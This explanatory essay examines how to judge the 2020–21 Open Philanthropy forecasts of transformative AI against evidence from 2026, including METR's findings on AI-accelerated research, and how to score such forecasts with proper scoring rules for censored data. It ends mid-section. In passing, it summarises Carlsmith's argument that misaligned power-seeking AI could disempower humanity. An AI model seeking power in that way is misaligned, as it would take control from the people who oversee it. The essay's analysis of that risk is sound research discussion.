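# Judging long-range AI timeline forecasts before their dates arrive

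## The forecasts published in 2020 and 2021

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or effect on the world. In 2020 and 2021, researchers at Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-making foundation, published several such forecasts. The best known spread the probability of "transformative AI", meaning AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution, over most of a century. People who work on the risks of advanced AI adopted these forecasts as reference points and soon began to argue about how accurate they were proving to be.

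In *AI Timelines* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then the foundation's co-chief executive, put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Nothing that happens in 2026 can refute those numbers. Karnofsky expected the year to end without transformative AI, and although he gave its arrival that year a chance of perhaps a few percent, events that unlikely do happen. People are already judging the forecasts, however. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that the most prominent forecast's date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible".

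A forecast distribution gives a probability for every possible arrival date, and F(t) is the probability that the event happens by date t. Karnofsky's three figures are points on the curve of F(t). His curve starts at zero in 2021 and rises by about two thirds of a percentage point a year until it passes 10% in 2036. It then rises by about 1.7 points a year, crossing 50% in 2060, and by about 0.4 points a year after that, reaching two thirds in 2100.

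The line crosses 50% at the median date, by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. The low part of the curve before 2036 is the early tail. The late tail is the remaining third of the probability, which covers every date after 2100 and the possibility that the event never happens. Because "never" has some probability, the curve has no well-defined average date, which is one reason to quote medians. The summary "AI in 2060" keeps only one point on the curve and omits both tails, including the early tail, which is the part that events in the 2020s can test.

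### Why a foundation wanted forecasts

Open Philanthropy grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell and drew most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In *Biological Anchors* (2022), Alexander put its funds at $20 billion and guessed that this was most of the money available for AI safety. Part of its giving was longtermist, meaning it aimed at effects on the far future. The timing of advanced AI matters a good deal for those grants, because a programme that trains researchers over twenty years is a poor use of money if the technology arrives in five.

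In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years above 10%, which is why the year 2036 recurs in the later reports. By his account, he and his colleagues then presented the arguments to AI researchers and economists, and found that they could not state their case precisely enough for anyone to criticize it. So the staff wrote technical reports, published them and commissioned outside reviews. Machine learning researchers reviewed the report on biological anchors and academics who study probability reviewed the one on priors, but the long-run growth model had no such review.

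Ajeya Cotra, a senior researcher at the foundation, wrote the most discussed of the reports, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). David Roodman extrapolated the growth of the world economy. Tom Davidson asked what someone should believe if they knew only how long and how hard people had tried to build AI. Joe Carlsmith examined whether power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe, and needed a date to do so. They forecast slightly different events.

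| Forecaster | Event | Figures | Origin of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra (2020) | A project can afford the computation to train a transformative model | about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050, 78% by 2100 | Model |
| Cotra (2020) | Transformative AI | about 15% by 2036, median about 2050 | Personal judgment, close to the model |
| Roodman (2020) | Explosive growth of the world economy | between 2043 and 2065 | Statistical model |
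| Davidson (2021) | AI that matches people at virtually any cognitive task | about 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060, 20% by 2100 | Model with judged inputs |
| Carlsmith (2021) | Advanced planning AI becomes feasible to build | 65% by 2070 | Personal judgment |
| Karnofsky (2021) | Transformative AI | more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060, about two thirds by 2100 | Personal judgment |

### How the biological anchors model works

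Cotra narrowed the question of when transformative AI will arrive to the question of when an AI project could obtain enough computation to train a single model that would transform the world if many copies of it were run. In a 2022 guide to the report, the research organisation Epoch AI gives the main reasons for focusing on computation. Many machine learning methods began to work only decades after they were invented, when researchers got bigger computers. Computation, unlike better ideas, also has a unit of measurement, the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation by a computer. Training AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, took about 10²³ FLOP and was one of the largest training runs known in 2020.

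The model has four steps. The first estimates how much computation the training would take with the algorithms of 2020. No one had trained such an AI model, so Cotra looked for guidance to the human brain, the one known example of general intelligence. A biological quantity used this way is called an anchor. Carlsmith had earlier estimated for the foundation that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. The middle of that range, 10¹⁵, corresponds to about 10¹⁵ synapses each firing about once a second, at one FLOP per firing. Cotra allowed the AI model ten times as much, 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, because the networks of 2020 seemed somewhat less efficient than brains.

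That is the cost of running the model. The cost of training it follows, in most of the anchors, from a formula:

Training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)

F is the computation per "subjective second", the time in which the model takes in as much data as a person does in one second (for reading, three or four words). P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a network learns. Cotra put it at about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain. K and α come from theory and past training runs, and the term in brackets is the number of data points that a network with P parameters needs. H, the effective horizon length, is the length of one data point, which is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. H is about a second for predicting the next word of a text, but it might be years for founding a company.

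H is where the trouble lies. Cotra argued that models trained on short horizons could probably do a lot of useful work, such as customer service and routine programming. But a transformative model might need abilities that natural selection shaped over whole generations, and training for those might need feedback just as slow. She thought every value from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible, and split the neural network anchor into three versions accordingly. Epoch AI's guide gives these medians and weights:

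| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in a brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized network, H from 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, long horizon | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | H from 1,000 to 1 million seconds | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
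| Neural network, long horizon | H from 1 million to 1 billion seconds | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | Every anchor is far too low | – | 10% |

(Alexander's essay has the weights on the short and long horizons the other way round, 20% and 15%. The three add up to 65% in both accounts.)

The two extreme rows, lifetime and evolution, need no formula for data. Thirty-two years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second performs about 10²⁴ FLOP by adulthood. Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor is much higher, because human inventions tend to do worse than nature on comparable measures of efficiency, and because a requirement that low would have meant that something the size of AlphaStar had a real chance of being transformative. For evolution, Alexander reproduces the arithmetic as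 10¹⁶ seconds, times 10²⁰ animals alive at any moment, times 10⁵ FLOP per second for each animal, treating them all as nematode worms. The top and bottom rows of the table differ by thirteen orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

The other three steps concern what a project can afford. In the second, better algorithms reduce the computation required, which Cotra assumed would halve every two to three years. In the third, the price of computation halves about every two and a half years. The fourth is willingness to spend on one training run, which starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's output. Each trend has a limit.

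The steps fit together in one inequality. Write R for the FLOP required with 2020 algorithms, A(t) for the gain from better algorithms since then, G(t) for the FLOP that a dollar buys and S(t) for the dollars a project will spend. The project can train the model once

S(t) × G(t) × A(t) ≥ R

S × G is the training computation that the money buys. Multiplying it by A, the gain from better algorithms since a base year, gives effective compute. F(t) is the probability that R is no greater than the effective compute available at date t. In Alexander's round numbers, a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, so a training run of 10³³ FLOP would have cost ten quadrillion dollars.

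R is a wide probability distribution, while price and spending each follow a single projected line, as does algorithmic progress within each anchor. Nearly all the width of the final curve therefore comes from the biological estimates of R. An error in one of the trends instead shifts the whole curve earlier or later. This difference matters for any check made in the 2020s, because only the trends can be measured now.

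### What the model gave and what Cotra believed

With Cotra's best-guess inputs, the curve passes 10% in 2031 and 50% in 2052, and reaches about 78% in 2100. The ceilings on the trends and the 10% reserved for "none of these" keep it from going much higher. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting more precision than the method had. She also published conservative and aggressive runs of the same model, with medians of about 2090 and 2040. Changing the inputs in ways she considered defensible could therefore move the median by half a century.

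Alexander ran Cotra's spreadsheet with his own assumptions. He changed the weights on the anchors, cut the largest possible budget to a tenth, slowed economic growth and the fall in prices, and sped up algorithmic progress. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. Some of his changes offset each other, though, and a comparison with Cotra's own aggressive and conservative runs suggests that the median is more sensitive to the inputs than this small shift implies.

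Cotra's personal forecast was separate from the model's but close to it. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) gives her original position as about 15% by 2036, with a median of about 2050. The model's best-guess run gave about 18% by 2036. The small gap is consistent with her view that the model's probabilities were too high for early dates, since regulation and other unforeseen obstacles could cause delay. She also thought they were too low for late dates, since by then researchers would probably have found approaches that do not depend on scaling up the methods of 2020. She described the 2022 figures for her earlier view as approximate because her probabilities had "bounced around quite a lot" from day to day.

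Even the model's output rests largely on judgment. Cotra chose the weights herself, including 30% for medium horizons and 5% for a human lifetime, rather than deriving them from a data set. The trend lines also involved choices, which she researched to varying degrees. Rose Hadshar, who worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a comparison of Cotra's inputs with those of tournament forecasters, collected Cotra's remarks on the subject. In them, Cotra admitted to doing "very little research" on how fast algorithms improve and to spending less time on that part of the model than on any of the other three. She called her hardware price forecasts "the most likely to be knowably mistaken" of all her estimates, since she had neither read the semiconductor industry's forecasts nor interviewed any hardware experts.

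Cotra put similar warnings at the front of the report, which opens by stating that it is a work in progress and does not represent the foundation's institutional view. When she released it in September 2020 with the post *Draft report on AI timelines*, she described the quantitative estimates as "very much in flux", said there might well be errors, and asked readers not to share key graphs on social media. *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview with her on the podcast AXRP in May 2021, still described the report as a draft. These warnings don't excuse a bad forecast, but a fair reader in 2020 would have treated the median as tentative because of them. They also identify the inputs in which Cotra most expected to find mistakes.

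### Forecasts from the historical record

In a 2021 report, Davidson estimated the probability that someone would build a machine with general human ability by 2036, without using evidence about brains. He imagined a person who had gone into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that founded the field, and had learned since then only how much effort went into AI and that no one had yet built such a machine. Davidson called the probability this person should assign a "semi-informative prior", a starting point to be adjusted for everything the person was not told.

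The simplest version treats each calendar year as a trial that may succeed or fail. If the chance in the first year is 1/X, then under Davidson's preferred rule the chance in the next year, after n years of failure, is 1/(X + n). The probability that the next m years fail as well comes to

(X + n − 1) / (X + n + m − 1)

If X = 300, then after 64 years of failure up to 2020, the chance of failure continuing for 16 more years, to 2036, is 363/379, or about 96%. That leaves a 4% chance of success. Laplace's rule of succession, a classical formula for estimating the chance of something that has never yet happened, amounts to X = 2 and gives a 20% chance of success. Davidson rejected it because it implies that researchers had an even chance of succeeding in the first year.

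The result depends mostly on X, which has to be chosen by judgment. Davidson compared AI with other ambitious technologies and favoured first-year chances between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. He then counted trials in other ways, by growth in researcher-years or in the computation used for the largest systems. Both were rising fast, so these methods placed many trials in the years before 2036 and raised the probability. A weighted mixture of these versions, with 10% set aside for the possibility that such AI is impossible, gave the central estimate of 8%. Other inputs that he found plausible gave anything from 1% to 18%. With X at 300, 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364, and Davidson concluded that the failures so far are weak evidence against success soon.

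Roodman's model of 2020 has no AI in it at all. He fitted a curve with random shocks to estimates of world output over some twelve thousand years, a span in which growth has tended to speed up as the economy got larger. In its bare form, without the shocks, the equation is

dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

where Y is output and a and b are positive constants. Ordinary exponential growth is the case b = 0. With b above zero, growth feeds on itself so strongly that Y becomes infinite at a finite date. No economy can do that, so the result is best taken as a sign that past acceleration, if it resumed, would bring drastic change within decades. Karnofsky summarises the projection as explosive growth, above 30% a year, starting between 2043 and 2065. He used it to argue that a transformation this century would not be out of keeping with history, and did not count it among his probability estimates for AI.

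### Carlsmith's premise and Karnofsky's summary

Carlsmith's 2021 report breaks the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI into six premises, each with a probability conditional on those before it. Only the first is about timing. It states that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, act strategically and outperform the best humans at important tasks. Carlsmith gave this 65%. The other five cover questions such as whether people will have strong incentives to build these systems and whether misaligned ones would end up disempowering humanity. The six probabilities, which Carlsmith presented as subjective estimates, multiply to roughly 5%. The early arrival of capable AI would bear directly on only the first premise and leave the other five unsettled, although the 5% is sometimes cited alongside timeline forecasts as though it were one of them.

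Karnofsky's three probabilities, given at the start of this section, came last and drew on the other forecasts, though he did not use a formula to combine them. For comparison, he listed Cotra's model (in his summary, more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100), a survey of AI researchers (about 20% by 2036, 50% by 2060 and 70% by 2100) and Davidson's much lower figures. Averaging the three for 2060 would give about 40%. He settled on 50%, which fits with his using Davidson's work to test whether early AI faced a very heavy burden of proof, and hardly at all as a rival estimate.

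Karnofsky acknowledged that there was "no active, robust expert consensus" behind even the claim of a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), his plain-language account of Cotra's method, he called it the most informative forecast he knew of, but said the large number of assumptions it needs made it less reliable. In a further essay, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard and defended the model as a way to set rough limits on the date.

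The forecasts also depend on one another. Cotra took an estimate of the brain's computation from Carlsmith's earlier study, Davidson took projections of computing prices and spending from Cotra's draft, and Karnofsky relied on both Cotra and Davidson. Agreement among them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasts would be, and an error in Cotra's trend lines would have affected at least two of the other forecasts.

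## What event would settle the forecasts, and whether it has happened

Readers often miss that the forecasters differed in what they meant by arrival as well as in when they expected it. Cotra's model estimates when a certain amount of computation will become affordable. Alexander, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, calls its output "an AGI timeline", which would make it a date for artificial general intelligence, a machine that can do whatever a person can do.

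At least five different events appear in the reports and in the arguments about them. Epoch AI quotes the question Cotra uses her model to answer, and she described two more events in her AXRP interview. Karnofsky's wording comes from *Most Important Century*, his collected essays from Cold Takes, and Carlsmith's comes from his 2021 report.

| Event | Whose event it is | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Affordable compute | Cotra's model | The computation to train a transformative model becomes "attainable for an AI development project" |
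| Remote worker | Cotra, as the picture behind the anchors | AI that matches a person in quality, speed and cost across the work that "a human worker could do remotely" |
| Automated research | Karnofsky | "AI systems that automate scientific and technological advancement" |
| Strategic planning systems | Carlsmith | AI that makes plans, understands what power would bring it, and outperforms the best humans at tasks that "grant significant power in today's world" |
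| Explosive growth | Cotra, as the meaning of "transformative" | AI that "makes growth go 10x faster" |

Cotra argued that three of these events are linked. She told AXRP that an AI remote worker would be sufficient for explosive growth, and perhaps slightly more than necessary. She used the date when training such an AI became affordable as a stand-in for the date when it would exist. She said explosive growth might come sooner than this date suggests if many specialised models, with some hand-written programming, did the job together, or later if developers could pay for the computation but lacked the data or the training environments.

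Karnofsky began with a looser description, "AI powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future", which is too vague to settle a bet. He focused on automated research, which he called PASTA, because he thought it would be enough to bring about such a future.

### Affordable compute

Nobody can directly observe when the computation needed to train a transformative model becomes affordable. Analysts can estimate how much computation a project can afford, but they don't know R, the amount such a model requires. If someone trains one, the computation must have been affordable by then, and possibly years before. If no one does, the computation may still have been affordable, but something else the model needs may have been missing.

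The event could pass unnoticed, as the round numbers in the previous section illustrate. On Cotra's trend lines, a project in 2026 would spend about $1.4 billion and get about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, and better algorithms would multiply the result by about five. That comes to roughly 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute, a little under half the median requirement under the lifetime anchor. So even if every trend had gone as she projected, her model would leave a small chance that the event had already happened.

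Anyone who wants to score the model therefore has to substitute an observable event. Epoch AI's guide gives some support for doing this. The report defines impact more precisely, in terms of world output, but Epoch AI suspects that Cotra would have used the same anchors with a somewhat different definition. That seems right, because the figures for R come from brains and genomes and would not change if "transformative" meant growth of 15% a year instead of 30%. The natural substitute is the remote worker, since the anchors were meant to estimate the compute needed to train that kind of system.

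### A remote worker

The evidence is strong on how difficult a task AI can do, but weak on how wide a range of tasks it can do. In a review recorded in July, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Rob Wiblin reports that the best models often complete software tasks that take a professional 12 to 24 hours. By then METR, which measures what AI systems can do, had run out of tasks hard enough to test them. In November, METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that abilities relevant to AI R&D were still rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

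The most striking case is mathematics, a single profession in which AI does things that almost no person can do. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems that carry a million-dollar prize. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, followed in November. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that solving them is only a proxy for understanding.

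A remote worker also has to do many kinds of work, but Wiblin points out that METR's tasks are clearly specified work in software, security and machine learning, where a computer can check the answer and developers can train on the result. By METR's rule of thumb, a model that succeeds half the time on tasks at a given level always completes a third of them, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest, so repeated attempts help only with the middle third. The people who set the benchmark times were new to the code, and an employee who knew it well might in some cases need a tenth of the time. Models struggled when researchers put them in charge of a real café and a shop, with staff, suppliers and government paperwork to handle.

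On the evidence of late 2026, no system does the range of things that a human worker can do remotely. But Cotra did not require a perfect match. She told AXRP that a transformative model could be superhuman at some things, have gaps in others, and be somewhat less capable than a person overall. A system that solves Millennium Prize problems but can't run a café roughly fits that description, and whether its gaps are too large is a matter of judgment. Her original report also gives a reason not to treat useful work as proof that a transformative model has arrived. Cotra thought that models trained on short horizons might fall well short of transformative but could still automate, or make much more efficient, over 5% of economically valuable labour.

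### Automated research

The best evidence on research comes from inside one company, Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR thought that most of the speed-up probably came from AI, and guessed that the share was perhaps 80%. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises these figures.

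A doubling of progress implies a larger effect on the researchers themselves. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the arithmetic. (She now works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Progress in capability comes from training computation and from better algorithms. The acceleration did not come from faster growth in computation, so the algorithms must have been improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally, a simple economic model gives

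speed-up of labour = (speed-up of algorithmic progress)²

and so a factor of four to nine. Cotra then raises this to about ten, since faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Informal reports from Anthropic's staff put the figure at about twelve.

The square depends on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. If labour counted for two thirds of the process, the exponent would be 1.5 and the range would fall to roughly three to five. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain. A direct experiment would help, and METR has piloted one. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants tried to make a training script run faster, using either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others reached in eight. The pilot compared two AI models on a single engineering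 task, so it can't confirm or refute a factor of ten over unaided work.

Karnofsky's event requires AI to replace the people who do research, and even a tenfold speed-up would leave people in the process. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, METR found that AI could not yet make "highly significant, fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described early signs of them. By this test, automated research has not arrived. It may not be far off in AI itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Anthropic's internal research is plausibly close to full automation by the end of 2027. But Karnofsky's definition covers science and technology in general, and a company that had automated the design of AI models would still have to wait for clinical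 trials and for factories to be built.

### Strategic planning systems

Carlsmith's event is the most likely to have happened already. His premise requires only that such systems be possible and affordable to build, not that they be widely used. They also don't have to beat the best humans at everything, just at some set of important tasks. AI agents that finish a day's programming make and carry out plans. The Navier–Stokes agents outperformed the best mathematicians on a problem that had been open for generations, and a leading company could afford to run them.

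The case against saying the event has happened depends on which tasks count. Carlsmith had in mind scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy, because he wanted to identify systems that could threaten human control. Proving theorems is scientific research, but it gives those who do it rather little power. The condition about understanding power is even harder to check. A language model can describe what an agent would gain by acquiring money or computers, but that does not show that it uses this knowledge in its own plans. A judge could say in 2026 that the definition has been met if they read it literally, but could reasonably wait if they read it in light of its purpose.

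The dispute has limited bearing on Carlsmith's accuracy. He gave a single probability, 65% by 2070, so systems that appear in 2026 would count the same as systems that appear in 2069.

### Explosive growth

The economic growth described in Cotra's draft has not happened. Davidson reports in Open Philanthropy's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* that the draft meant growth in world output of about 20–30% a year. Cotra told AXRP that the world economy would double every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* of October 2025 projected an ordinary growth rate of 3.1% for 2026.

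The spread of AI through business is substantial but far from complete. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) cites a Census Bureau survey in which a quarter of American businesses, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, use AI. Wiblin puts the industry's capital spending on AI in 2026 at perhaps $600 billion, which is a huge sum for one industry but about half a percent of world output.

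In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that this gap will close slowly. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research. But they think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The word "transformative" settles little, since they also apply it to AI and plainly do not mean growth of 20–30% a year.

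Their argument has some historical support. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David described how American factories took about four decades after the first central power stations to get large productivity gains from electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked to suit it. The objection is that AI, unlike a dynamo, can do some of the redesigning. A cheap AI remote worker could also staff new firms that had no old habits to change. How much that would shorten the delay is central to the disagreement, and the evidence so far comes from systems that are not yet remote workers.

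If Kapoor and his colleagues are right, the problem also affects Cotra's own definition. She told AXRP that a transformative model is one that, if dropped into the world of the day, would lead the economy to double within a couple of years. If organisations are slow, a model would need to be far more capable than a good remote worker to do that. The anchors don't account for this extra capability, so the anchors' dates would be too early for explosive growth even if they were right for the remote worker.

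### How far the choice of event moves the date

Suppose, for illustration, that AI research is almost fully automated in 2027, an AI remote worker exists in 2030 and world growth first reaches 20% in 2045. Interpolating between Karnofsky's three published points gives a probability of about 4% by 2027, 6% by 2030 and 25% by 2045. A critic who chose the automation of AI research as the deciding event would conclude that Karnofsky had been badly wrong, because it came within the earliest 4% of his distribution. Looking at the same history, a defender who chose growth would call 2045 an unremarkable outcome for a forecast with a median of 2060.

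Measuring growth adds a further delay. No one can confirm a year of 20% growth until the year is over and agencies have published the figures. A test that required world output to double in two and a half years would take at least that long to pass.

### Who would decide

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a question from the institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk that depends on one person's judgment. Question 51 asks whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Skilled generalist forecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts in the field gave it 9%.

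The rule is easy to apply and leaves little room for argument about the outcome, but it changes what people are forecasting. A forecaster might see a 10% chance of AGI by 2030, an 80% chance that Bostrom would affirm it if it existed, and a 2% chance that he would affirm it if it didn't. That forecaster should answer 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.02, or 9.8%. This is almost the same as the original 10%, but nearly a fifth of it comes from the chance that Bostrom wrongly affirms AGI. He might also decline to comment, or change his idea of what AGI means. His answer would not settle any of the five events in the table, because the question is about AGI.

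Companies know far more about their own systems than any philosopher does, and Anthropic has in effect judged whether the event has happened. Its safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra describes it, the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the increase to AI. At the start of November 2026, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November, Cotra wrote that it appeared to have crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic wrote in an amended S-1 that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

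METR had by then raised a similar doubt about earlier models, judging it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. So informed judges disagreed by up to several months about a threshold defined in numbers. They would have much more room to disagree about "comparable to the Industrial Revolution". The company's declaration is also a poor guide to dates, because the phrase "observes or expects" lets Anthropic meet the threshold before the acceleration has occurred.

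An outside evaluator such as METR has less of a stake in the answer, but it depends on the company for access. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public can't check much of the verdict.

Official statistics avoid that problem. The 2022 tournament also has questions, resolving in 2030, on labour force participation in rich countries and on the share of American output from software and information services. Growth in world output would be the most direct statistic for Cotra's definition. False alarms are unlikely, because the world economy has never grown at anything near 20% in a year. But a judge who relied on growth alone might have nothing to report until long after AI remote workers and automated laboratories were common.

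A panel could judge the earlier events by voting on each one separately every year, using definitions fixed in advance. The main weakness is that its standard could drift as members stopped being impressed by what they had grown used to. Fixed definitions would limit this, and so would publishing the votes, because later readers could see whether the standard had changed. Growth statistics would decide the last of the five events. Each forecaster could then be judged on the event he or she had named.

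## Scoring a forecast of a date before the event occurs

Once a judge has chosen an event, they can score a forecast of its date every year, even if the event has not happened. Meteorologists and medical statisticians routinely do this. Seven-day flood forecasts often end without a flood, and many clinical trials end while most of the patients are still alive. The judge then knows only that the event had not happened by a certain date, which statisticians call right-censoring. The same is true of AI timeline forecasts, but there is only one event to judge them by, whereas a hospital has thousands of patients.

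### Proper scores, calibration and sharpness

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number, here a penalty, so lower is better. The rule is proper if forecasters minimize their expected penalty by stating the probabilities they believe. It is strictly proper if stating any other probabilities would raise their expected penalty.

Plausible rules can fail this test. Suppose the penalty for giving an event a probability of q is 1 − q if it happens and q if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is 30% expects a penalty of 0.3(1 − q) + 0.7q, or 0.3 + 0.4q, and so does best by reporting zero. The logarithmic rule, with penalties of −ln q and −ln(1 − q), removes this temptation. If the forecaster believes the probability is p, the expected penalty is

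−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

and it is lowest when q = p.

Forecasters want their probabilities to be calibrated and sharp. *Countdown Regression* (Avati, Duan and colleagues, 2018) illustrates calibration with the weather: rain should fall on about 80% of the days given an 80% chance of rain. A forecaster who quoted the yearly average chance of rain every morning would be well calibrated but of little use. Sharp forecasts concentrate the probability on a narrow range of outcomes. A proper score measures calibration and sharpness at once, as Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) explain in *Forecaster's Dilemma*.

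Statisticians have often used improper scores for censored data without realizing it. *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (Yanagisawa, 2023) lists several popular measures from medical research that later work found to be improper, including a rule that Avati and colleagues had presented as proper.

### The censored logarithmic score

The density of a forecast, f(t), is the rate at which F(t) rises, in probability per year. The logarithmic penalty is −ln f(t), where t is the date of the event, so it cannot be calculated before the event occurs.

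Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, describe a general remedy, which is to censor the forecast in the same way as the outcome and then score it. A judge who stops looking at a cutoff date c will learn either the exact date of the event, if it came by then, or simply that it did not. The forecast gives a density of f(t) to each date up to c and a probability of 1 − F(c) to everything later. Applying the logarithmic rule to these gives

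−ln f(t) if the event happened at date t, no later than c

−ln(1 − F(c)) if it had not happened by c

To see that the rule is proper, suppose a forecaster believes a distribution G with density g but reports F. The expected penalty is higher than the penalty for honesty by

∫₀ᶜ g(t) ln[g(t)/f(t)] dt + (1 − G(c)) ln[(1 − G(c))/(1 − F(c))]

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two censored forecasts. It is never negative, and it is zero only if F and G agree up to the cutoff c. The forecaster therefore has an incentive to report honest probabilities for every date up to c, but no incentive either way for later dates.

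Yanagisawa, like most people in the field, assumes that the cutoff is independent of when the event happens. The assumption fails in a clinical trial if patients drop out because they are getting worse. It would also fail for AI forecasts if critics decided to judge them in the week after a startling new model came out. To avoid this, critics should fix the assessment dates in advance.

Measuring density per month instead of per year raises every penalty for an event that has happened by ln 12, or about 2.5, but doesn't change the gap between two forecasters' penalties. That gap is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is under one forecast than under the other. Lerch and colleagues use this connection to explain the score's statistical power. If one of two forecasts is the true distribution, then by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test with the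 same rate of false alarms is better at telling them apart than a test based on the likelihood ratio.

The main complaint about the logarithmic score is that it is too harsh. A forecaster who put nearly all the probability on 2029 and almost none on 2030 gets an enormous penalty if the event comes in January 2030. Avati and colleagues argue that this harshness pushes people towards forecasts that are too wide.

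### A score that counts every deadline

Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, recommend a gentler alternative alongside it, the threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score, or threshold-weighted CRPS:

∫₀ᶜ (F(s) − 1{t ≤ s})² ds

The term 1{t ≤ s} is 0 for deadlines before the event and 1 from the event onwards. For each deadline s, the squared difference is the Brier score, a standard proper score for yes-or-no forecasts, for the claim that the event will happen by s. The integral adds up these scores for all deadlines from the start of the forecast to the cutoff c. If the event has not happened by c, the penalty is the integral of F(s)², so the forecast is still penalized for probability it put on the elapsed years. Because the result is a length of time, a forecast that misses by a month receives a small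 penalty.

Both scores ignore how a forecaster divides the probability after c. Suppose two forecasters give identical forecasts up to the end of 2026, with a total probability of 40% by then. One puts the remaining 60% on 2027 and the other puts it on "never". They get the same censored score at the end of 2026, even though by then they disagree about almost everything that matters for planning.

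Single-date forecasts are harder to score than full probability distributions. Taggart and colleagues prove that no scoring method of this kind can fairly assess a forecast of the mean date under a fixed cutoff, since two forecasts can agree on everything up to the cutoff and still have different means. Medians and other percentiles can be scored. People have mostly used medians to debate AI timelines, but a median after the cutoff counts only as "later than the cutoff", so in 2026, medians of 2040 and 2090 get the same score.

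### The forecaster's dilemma

Waiting for some events to happen and checking who predicted them is a flawed alternative to censored scores. Taggart and colleagues, who work at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, simulated the problem with 10,000 invented products from an assembly line. The time until each product fails is the sum of three random periods, averaging three months, two months and one month. Five forecasters give a probability distribution for each failure time, and the table shows their average CRPS penalties in months.

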